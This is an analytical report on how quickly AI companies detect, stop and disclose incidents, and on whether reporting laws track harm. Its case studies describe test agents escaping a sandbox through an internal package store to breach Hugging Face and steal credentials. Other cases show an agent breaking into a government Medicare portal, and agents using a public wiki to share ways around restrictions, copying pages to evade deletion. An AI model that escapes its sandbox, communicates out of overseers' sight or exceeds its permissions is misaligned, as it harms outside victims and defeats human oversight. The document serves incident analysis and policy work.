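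Campos had this kind of user in mind when he suggested a one-day limit. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and at the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Ten days looks slow because, at even one request per second, an account left open for an extra day could make 86,400 more requests.

But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the hackers got into their victims' systems before mid-September or during those ten days. If they got in before, faster bans would have prevented none of the break-ins, and only earlier detection could have helped. Banning an account also doesn't remove a hacker from a victim's network. The victim has to do that by changing passwords and closing whatever let the hacker in. The time Anthropic took to warn each organisation may therefore have mattered more than the time it took to ban each account, but Anthropic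 gives no separate figure for how long the warnings took.

### Three starting points for the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers to look for answers to a test OpenAI had set them. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack flawed software. OpenAI ran the test on computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

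The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. From May, agents used it to leave messages for one another, and later to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives times to the minute, far more detail than exists for the other four cases.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in Artifactory |
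| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to take Artifactory offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals its internal settings to an agent |
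| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to act on the alert of 19 July. It stopped the test 22 days after the alert of 27 June and nearly eight weeks after the internal team noticed something wrong in late May. A company that chose its own starting point could truthfully publish any of these three figures as its response time.

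The shortest figure is also the least relevant to Hugging Face, because the breach there had ended almost six days before OpenAI's alert. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last recorded action there came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Stopping the test immediately after the alert would therefore not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face.

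Stopping the test sooner would have protected OpenAI's own systems. While staff were investigating on 19 July, agents stole credentials and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a company store. They also gained control of the machine running Artifactory. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the test, an agent solved one of the test's challenges.

A rough calculation suggests that earlier detection would have helped more than a faster response. Suppose a monitor had raised an alert at 04:38 on 11 July, when the Hugging Face server first revealed its settings, and OpenAI had taken as long to respond as it did on 19 July. Staff would have begun stopping the test at 10:12. The agents didn't run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07 that day. They would already have had some stolen credentials, but staff could have prevented most of what followed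 without responding any faster than they did.

OpenAI reported that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company had turned some of them off for the test because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

The response on 5 July failed in a different way. Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt Artifactory online by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. They had removed the shared password and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Under most definitions, the response time would end there and count as a good result. Less than 47 hours later, the agents were back on the internet through another flaw. The decision to restart the tests was what mattered, and a response interval doesn't measure it.

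OpenAI might have decided differently if the staff handling the July incident had known what their colleagues saw in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. American hospitals had a similar problem when no department was responsible for the whole wait. OpenAI now plans to define which signals staff must escalate and who can stop a run.

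Notification was quick, though unusual, once OpenAI understood what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, but the later technical report gives 17 July.

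On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them, which is how the companies realised they were investigating the same incident. The notification time was therefore less than a day. The notification helped Hugging Face identify the attacker, but it came a week too late to help contain the attack.

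Hugging Face's own delays are harder to measure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker moving through its systems over a weekend but doesn't say when staff first saw an alert. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

AI companies' safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but these refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it thought would usually take days.

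### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
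|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

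*OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) counts the delay from 18 June to 10 September. This combines an American date with an Australian one, because the breach happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in America. The actual delay was about 83 days.

OpenAI couldn't have reduced the harm by containing the agent faster in August. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 am one morning, and the company found no evidence that the agent kept its access or saw patients' records.

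The remaining danger was the flaw, which anyone else could have found during the 83 days. OpenAI explained in its email that a model had used it to run commands on the server without an account or password, and had read internal files. The email also told the agency that the agent had created a small test file. This confirmed Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's claim that the agent had written files to the server, which was still in dispute when he announced the breach.

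The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident are partly understandable, since its staff found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. A real-time monitor might have caught it the same morning. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government server and had not written to the owner, though it may have needed some of that time to check what the agent had done. The notification time could be longer than 29 days, because 12 August is only the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident.

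The email then went to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day. Staff found it almost 36 hours later. If a provider's notification time ends when it sends the email, the figure will exclude delays like this one, which a phone call to the agency's security team could have avoided. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email, and the Australian government caused most of that delay.

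Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the breach and its response. The company said the model was for internal use only and didn't have the safeguards it applies to public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

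### The German wiki

In the same months, OpenAI's agents took over much of DSEWiki, a largely dormant German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents were working on timed research tasks and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. The wiki's very old software accepted edits through an ordinary page request, so the agents could use it to share answers and tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

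*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the dates that outside researchers established. Agents began posting on a public wiki on 24 May, and its human moderator noticed and started deleting the posts on 2 June. Activity increased sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. It stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Fortune (2026) says the episode lasted roughly two months, which fits only if the count includes test edits that agents made on another wiki on 11 May.

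The total number of posts also varies between reports. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki. The often-quoted figure of about 18,000 covers posts on all the sites the researchers examined, around 17,000 of them by suspected agents.

A faster stop would have reduced the harm more clearly in this incident than in the other four. Most of the edits came in one week, more than three weeks after the agents' first posts. OpenAI could have prevented most of the damage by stopping the agents at any time before 16 June, and stopping them within a minute would have prevented only a little more than stopping them within a fortnight.

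The moderator noticed the problem two weeks before the surge but could only delete pages by hand. Business Today (2026) reports that for several days the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. When the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The clean-up continued for five weeks after the June surge ended and took tens of hours in total. The harm was small compared with the other incidents, but one volunteer bore most of it.

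OpenAI hasn't said when it detected the activity, or whether it was responsible for the activity stopping on 22 June. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If it did so because of the wiki, it knew about the problem more than ten weeks before the public did. But if the agents stopped because their tasks had ended, OpenAI didn't contain anything.

The only evidence about when OpenAI learned of the German website incident comes from anonymous sources. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter that officials had known for "weeks" before their article, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, appeared on 4 September. Four people described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

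The public found out because researchers went looking for stray AI agents in late August. OpenAI confirmed its role within about a day of their report and promised a framework for disclosing such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). That was a fast response to the report, but it came weeks after OpenAI learned of the problem, and nobody outside the company can say how many.

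### Comparing the five cases

A handful of publicised cases can't show how common each kind of delay is. People heard about these incidents because someone died, a victim went public, the company chose to publish or outsiders searched for traces. After the researchers found the German wiki, they and others kept finding more affected websites, according to Fortune (2026). According to one account cited in Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, there have been tens of thousands of similar incidents across AI companies.

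The selection probably underrepresents fast account closures, because when a provider bans a fraudster or would-be attacker in time, usually nothing happens that would make the news. Four of the five cases also involve OpenAI. That may be due as much to how closely people have examined the company since July, and how much it has published, as to its record compared with its competitors'.

Investigators may still establish some of the missing dates. In August, 15 US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, and California's attorney general subpoenaed the company at the end of September.

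The table uses the intervals defined at the start. "Action" means a ban in the top two rows and stopping the agents in the others.

| Incident | Onset to first signal | First signal to action | Learning of it to telling others | Would faster action on the account or run have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Not public | Not public; ban in June 2025 | No referral to police in the eight months before the attack | Probably not; the missing step was the referral |
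| Espionage campaign | Not public | Up to about 10 days, depending on the account | Victims: exact times not public. Public: about 2 months | Unclear without the dates of the break-ins |
| Hugging Face | Warning signs came about 6 weeks before the breach | 5.5 hours, 22 days or nearly 8 weeks, depending on the signal | Hugging Face: same day. Public: next day | Not after the 19 July alert; possibly after the earlier ones |
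| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | None; the agent had already finished | Agency: at least 29 days. Public: at least 43 days, through the government | Only within the first hour or so |
| German wiki | 9 days for the moderator; not public for OpenAI | Not public; the June surge ended 20 days after the moderator noticed | Public: weeks, exact number not public | Yes, at any time before 16 June |

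## What AI incident reporting deadlines measure

OpenAI told the Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal about the breach at least 29 days after recording it. Several laws now limit such delays, and OpenAI has set limits for itself. All of these limits apply to notification time, so a company can meet them even if it took months to notice an attack.

### Six sets of deadlines

Most of these rules are new. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

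American states have since passed their own laws. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 allow 72 hours, and both take effect at the start of 2027.

One of the EU AI Act's two reporting duties, in Article 55, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies this deadline in days. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the code allows 2 to 15 days depending on severity. The company must then send updates every four weeks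 and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for software developers, lists the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days after a death and 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases. When the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

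OpenAI's deadlines are voluntary. They come from its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, and cover cases in which a model does something its developers didn't intend. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving third parties, will take longer and have no fixed deadline.

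| Rule | Clock start | Limit | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer reasonably believes, or determines, that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | From January 2027 |
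| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None given | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Company learns that its model played a part | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | None of its own | Since August 2025, for companies that sign |
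| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider learns of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Set by each country | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| OpenAI's framework | Probably OpenAI's choice of track | 6 or 12 business days, or no fixed limit | The public | None | Since September 2026 |

California's maximum fine for a late report is much smaller than the EU's. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so its $1 million maximum is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $300 million.

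### One incident with six due dates

None of these clocks starts when the incident does. Suppose that in April 2027 an AI agent attacks a hospital, and the company running the agent handles it like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 5 April | The agent breaks into the hospital's network |
| Thursday 8 April | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which nobody reads |
| Monday 12 April | An employee reads the alert, sees that the company's own agent is attacking a hospital, and stops it |
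| Thursday 15 April | The hospital tells the company that a machine failed during the attack and injured a patient |
| Wednesday 21 April | Investigators confirm that the agent caused the failure, and managers classify the case as a critical safety incident |

The agent has stopped and nobody is in further danger, so assume that California's 24-hour rule doesn't apply. The other deadlines would be:

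| Rule | Clock start | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 12 April | 17 April |
| RAISE Act, counting from a reasonable belief | 15 April | 18 April |
| RAISE Act, counting from a determination | 21 April | 24 April |
| SB 53, if a reasonable belief counts as discovery | 15 April | 30 April |
| SB 53, if discovery requires confirmation | 21 April | 6 May |
| Framework like OpenAI's, minor investigation | 21 April | 7 May |

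The earliest and latest dates are 20 days apart, and less than half of that gap comes from the clocks starting at different times. The latest date might not apply, because the case involves a third party, the hospital, so a company with a framework like OpenAI's might choose the slow track and have no deadline.

New York has two rows because the wording, or at least the official description of it, changed. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced an amended version that December, her office described the limit as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. In the example, the second version gives the company six more days to report.

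The date on which a company "learns of" an incident is open to argument. A regulator could say that the company knew on 8 April, when its own software raised the alert, which would make the EU report due on 13 April. European data protection regulators faced the same question with their 72-hour limit for reporting leaks of personal data. They allow a short investigation and treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a leak has occurred.

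Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing that its system caused it, or probably did, and "in any event" within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, instead describes the deadlines as starting once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has also established this link. Under that reading, a company could postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

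A deadline that runs from classification has the same weakness. America's securities regulator gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after they decide that it matters to investors. It also requires them to make that decision "without unreasonable delay", which is vague but gives the regulator something to enforce.

### Late detection postpones the deadline

If the alert about the hospital had sat unread for another four weeks, and everything after it had also happened four weeks later, every due date in the table would have been four weeks later too. The agent would have had access to the hospital for five weeks instead of one, and the company could still have reported on time under every rule.

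OpenAI's first disclosures under its framework may include a real example. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in all six cases within the previous six months, or since mid-March. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that the incidents themselves occurred in that period. But Fried and Sabin date the earliest one to October, when a model uploaded data to a public file-hosting service without asking the user. If OpenAI and Fried and Sabin are both right, that upload went unobserved for at least four months and then took up to six more to reach the public, so a six-day limit on the final stage would have changed very little.

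Companies that lose personal data show a similar pattern. Redscan, a British security company, analysed 182 reports that businesses sent to Britain's data protection regulator in the year to April 2018, just before the 72-hour limit took effect. On average, the businesses took 60 days to discover a breach and another 21 to report it. If they had all reported three days after discovery, the average time from breach to report would have fallen from 81 days to 63, because the limit doesn't cover the 60 days before discovery.

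The deadlines also don't require a company to contain an incident by a certain time. It is easy enough to ask companies how quickly they could do so. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it could return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this in the past year. This is a claim about what the company can do, not a record of how it handled real incidents, but it is more closely related to preventing harm than the date on which a company notifies a regulator.

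### What early notice can prevent

A reporting deadline can still reduce harm if someone who receives the report can act on it. If OpenAI had been required to warn the owner of the Medicare portal within five days of recording the breach, the agency would have known about the flaw by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

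But none of the laws in the table requires a company to warn the victim. The reports go to a state office or the EU's AI Office, which would have to pass the warning on for it to reach the victim. Privacy laws may require a separate notice if personal data leaked. OpenAI's framework does lead to publication, but cases with outside victims are the most likely to fall on the track with no time limit. OpenAI can still warn a victim privately before it publishes.

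Regulators can also use the reports to identify harmful patterns, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for this purpose. If three companies each report that an agent escaped through the same widely used software, a regulator could notice a pattern that no single company would see and warn a fourth. This benefit depends more on companies reporting every relevant incident than on whether they take five days or fifteen.

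Critics usually object that short deadlines will lead companies to report before they know what happened. In more than nine in ten reports in Redscan's sample, the company either didn't specify the impact of the breach or said it didn't know the impact yet. Short deadlines can also overwhelm the regulator. In September 2018, a few months after the 72-hour limit took effect, Britain's deputy information commissioner said his office was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches. Roughly a third of the calls came from organisations that decided, after talking to his staff, that they didn't need to report anything.

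The newer rules deal with part of this problem. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. According to act legal, the Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A poor first report therefore does the company little harm, but staff writing it during the first two days aren't stopping the attack.

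### Incidents that fit no category

Reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definitions, which are narrow. California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that someone has already died or been hurt, or that the harm comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

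Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI agent's escape so far has clearly met this standard, and that New York and Illinois use essentially the same one. The Hugging Face breach may come closest. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking skill rather than deception. But a prosecutor would still have to show that they deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

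None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, even if they had been in force there, because the user had not yet hurt anyone. The European definition of a serious incident refers to harm that has already happened, so the reporting period for a planned shooting would begin after the shooting.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta think it arguably didn't, because the breach caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

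One reason for the doubt is that the models were still in testing. In a legal commentary included in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the lawyer Zhang Ying points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. On a strict reading, a company would have to report a break-in by a released model but not the same break-in by a more capable model still in testing. All three OpenAI incidents described earlier happened during training or testing.

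The German wiki is the clearest example of a gap in the reporting deadlines. As Constantin observes, the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a website full of agents' messages is not obviously either. One volunteer lost tens of hours, which is real harm but far below that threshold. A regulator would still have wanted to know about it, since thousands of posts in which agents share ways around their restrictions may be better evidence of future risk than an ordinary data leak.

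OpenAI's framework is much broader. It could cover the wiki, and several of the six cases published on 16 September are not known to have harmed anyone. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of these, in which a model in training added instructions to its own summaries, including some to disregard its constraints. No law would have required OpenAI to publish this case.

The drawback of this breadth is that OpenAI decides everything else, including which track a case takes. A case that is "ready for disclosure" needs little further work, so the deadline of six business days should be easy to meet. OpenAI can put a hard case on the slow track, much as a hospital could exclude a late patient. It can also delay publication for security or legal reasons. The one internal check is that employees who think a case should be public can take it to senior leadership if overruled.

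### What companies have reported so far

There is little public information about compliance. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not the wiki incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had used in May. Independent researchers revealed that incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm the rest of the researchers' account.

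OpenAI formally reported only the most serious of these three incidents. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which could be correct under the law. Euractiv gives no date for the Hugging Face report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the code's five-day limit.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the EU AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These subjects relate more closely to detection and containment than the reporting deadlines do. Late reporting wasn't the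 stated problem in either case.

Google was slower to tell the public about a similar incident, in which its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google disclosed this nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Companies' preparations have improved a little. The Future of Life Institute reviewed about seven developers and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now has sections on detecting, triaging and externally reporting critical safety incidents. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports it receives. If the definition of a critical safety incident doesn't change, the first edition could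 cover very few reports.

### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

Laws that make companies disclose leaks of personal data are the best precedent, because researchers have measured their effect on harm. California's took effect in 2003, and nearly every other state copied it at different times over the following years. Researchers could therefore compare states that already had a law with those that didn't.

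In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari studied data from 2005 to 2017 and also found that the laws reduced identity theft only slightly.

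A 6% reduction in identity theft is worth having, since a notice costs little compared with a stolen identity. The reduction is small because breaches cause only some identity theft, and a notice helps only if the recipient acts on it before the thief uses the data. In a 2016 RAND Corporation survey, 44% of people who had received a notice already knew about the breach from another source. Many people did act, though, as 62% said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring.

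These studies also can't show what a shorter deadline would achieve. Most of the early state laws required notice "without unreasonable delay" instead of within a fixed number of days, so the studies compared states that required notice with states that didn't. Some of the benefit may have come from companies improving their security to avoid having to send an embarrassing letter, which they could do whether the letter was due in three days or thirty.

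AI reporting deadlines could have an even smaller effect. Under the state data-breach laws, people whose data had leaked received a warning and could freeze their credit or cancel a card. A hospital or a wiki moderator can't act on a confidential report to the AI Office unless an official tells them about it.

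## Which AI response intervals would track harm

A company can meet every reporting deadline while an attacker remains active for weeks. To find which interval it should shorten, we can model how harm builds up during an incident and estimate how much each interval contributes.

### Adding up the harm

Let h(t) be the rate of harm at time t after the misuse begins, for example in victims per day or files stolen per minute. If the provider stops the misuse at time T, the total harm is

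H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt + R

The integral is the total harm from onset until effective action, and R is the harm the same person does after returning under another account. T, the onset-to-action time, is the detection time plus the signal-to-action time.

The action has to be effective because closing an account doesn't always end the harm. People may keep answering a fraudster's emails for days after he loses the AI account he used to write them.

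A fraudster might work unnoticed for 20 days and lose his account one day after the first signal. If the provider halved the time from signal to action, he would operate for 20.5 days instead of 21. At a constant rate of harm, that would prevent about 2.4% of the harm, although the provider could truthfully report that it responds twice as fast. Halving the 20 days before detection would prevent about 48%.

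The rate of harm may not be constant. A scam could do most of its damage in the first days, or it could grow as the fraudster learns what works.

| Rate of harm | Prevented by halving signal-to-action time | Prevented by halving detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half every 5 days | 0.4% | 17% |
| Constant | 2.4% | 48% |
| Doubles every 5 days | 7% | 79% |

Halving the detection time prevents far more in every row, though it may also be much harder to do.

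Suppose an automated attack copies a company's files in three hours and sets off an alarm in the first minute. A provider that cut its response time from 24 hours to 12, or even to 3, would prevent none of the theft, because the copying would already be finished. A response in under three hours would prevent some of it, and a response after one hour would prevent about two thirds.

So a provider could halve its signal-to-action time and prevent 2.4% of the harm, or none. It would prevent half only if the signal came when the harm began and the harm then continued at a steady rate until the provider acted.

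The last term, R, can be larger than either delay. If half of all banned users come back each time and do as much harm as before, the average banned user uses two accounts and does twice the harm. Reducing the share who return from 50% to 40% would lower total harm by 17%, about seven times the reduction from responding faster to the 20-day fraud.

### Measured harm from phishing websites

AI companies don't publish the data outsiders would need to work out h(t). The closest measurements come from phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to collect passwords. As with AI misuse, somebody has to notice the abuse and get a company to shut it down.

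Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, checked about 1,700 ordinary phishing sites twice an hour until they disappeared. They used visitor statistics that some of the sites had left public to estimate that a site had about 18 victims if it was removed within a day of the first report, and 8 more for each further day. Removing a site after one day instead of three would cut the number of victims from 34 to 18. The estimate is rough, since only 20 sites had usable daily figures, but it suggests that even slow removal was worthwhile.

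A much larger study found that a faster response alone would help less. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded visits to phishing pages by 4.8 million victims over a year. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Defenders detected it about nine hours in, and browser warnings peaked seven hours later.

About 38% of the visits came after detection, so an instant response to every detection could have prevented at most those visits. Preventing the rest would have required earlier detection. The study covered only sites that imitated one financial company, so the split may be different elsewhere.

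Oest and colleagues also found that the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, so a median across all attacks would mostly describe the ones that very few people visited.

The companies that banks hire to remove phishing sites can time only what they know about. In September 2008, ordinary phishing sites lasted 52 hours on average, counted in the usual way from the first report. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, Moore, Clayton and Stern counted instead from the first spam email advertising each site, when the site was presumably already running, and the average rose to 134 hours. If the removal companies had halved the 52 hours, they would have shortened the 134-hour average by only 19%.

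Some of the missing time came from companies not sharing what they knew. According to a talk reported by CircleID (2008), sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them had never heard of them. That company's response times would not include those sites.

Hours online were also a poor measure of harm. One group of better organised attacks accounted for 3% of the sites and 32% of the hours online, but 68% of the spam. Moore and colleagues thought spam volume was the best guide to how many people each type of attack reached. An AI provider could count the messages an account sent instead of the hours it stayed open.

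### Matching the interval to the type of harm

The speeds in this table are rough judgements from the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Type of harm | Interval that could matter | Speed needed | Where prevention matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cyberattack | Onset-to-action time, and notification time for the victim | Minutes to a few hours | Attacks that finish before anyone can review them |
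| Scams | Onset-to-action time, including any replacement accounts | Hours | Users who can cheaply open new accounts |
| Planned violence | Time from a credible sign to a referral | Hours if an attack seems close, otherwise days | Chats that encourage the user's plans |
| Help with biological weapons | Time to restore a weakened safeguard | Days to weeks, if the weapon takes months to make | A single answer that gives most of the help |
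| AI agent outside its instructions | Time from the harmful step to a halt | Seconds to minutes | Steps that nobody can undo |

Cyberattacks are getting faster. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, a news report on the company's annual security review, writes that AI has cut some of the work after a break-in from days to minutes, including finding passwords, moving between machines and copying data. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, cites security researchers at Unit 42, who say attackers with AI agents breached one company's network in under ten hours. A provider that only just met Campos's one-day limit would have closed an account used in such an attack at least 14 hours too late to stop the breach.

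Human reviewers can't reliably decide within minutes whether a user is a criminal or a security researcher. Software could pause the account immediately and let a reviewer lift the pause. A wrongly suspected researcher would lose an hour of work instead of an account. The provider should then publish both the time to the pause and the time to the final decision, because a fast pause followed by a three-week review would be a serious burden on innocent users.

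Even pausing the account comes too late for an attack that needs only one piece of working code, so the provider would have to block the request for that code. If the attackers run an open model on their own computers, there is no account to pause and no provider response interval to measure.

Response times track harm better for scams, because scams need a steady supply of victims. The phishing studies suggest that each extra day adds harm and that the first day adds the most. But a provider that bans a scammer stops only the supply of new text. To stop the website or the messages already sent, it has to tell the bank, the email service or the web host, so notification time matters here too.

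With planned violence, h(t) is close to zero until the attack, when almost all the harm happens at once. Effective action prevents that harm only if it comes before the attack. Judging by Tumbler Ridge, closing the account probably isn't effective, so the useful interval runs from the first credible sign of a plan to when the police receive a report they can act on.

How quickly a company must refer a user to the police depends on how soon that person might act. If a planned attack has a one in 30 chance of happening on any given day, waiting a day carries a 3% risk of being too late, and waiting a week carries a 21% risk. If the person has said they will attack tomorrow, a day is far too long. Deciding which users to refer is harder than referring them quickly, and a company that speeds up referrals by asking fewer questions will send the police to more innocent users.

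### Restoring a weakened safeguard

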